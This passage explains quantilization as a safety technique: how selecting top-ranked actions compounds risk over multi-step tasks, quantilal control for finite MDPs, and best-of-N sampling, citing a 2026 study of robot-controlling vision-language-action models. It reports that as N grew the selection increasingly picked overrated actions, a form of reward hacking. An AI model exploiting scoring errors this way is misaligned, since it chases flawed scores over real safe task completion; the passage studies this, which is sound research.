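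The risk can also multiply over long tasks. If the agent chooses from the top tenth of actions at each of three decisions, a harmful sequence can become 1,000 times as likely. The designer can avoid this by ranking whole policies or episodes, but there are far more of them. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to MDPs with a finite number of states and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the task.

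Best-of-N sampling, a common way of using language models, is closely related. The model writes N answers and a scoring program picks the best, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as it was without the selection. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots from images and instructions. As N grew, the program increasingly picked actions it had scored too highly.

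A softer version picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. With 75 candidates, the better settings raised the share of tasks completed safely by about 8 to 9 percentage points from 43.8 percent. A very soft setting lost most of this gain because it made too little use of the scores. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.
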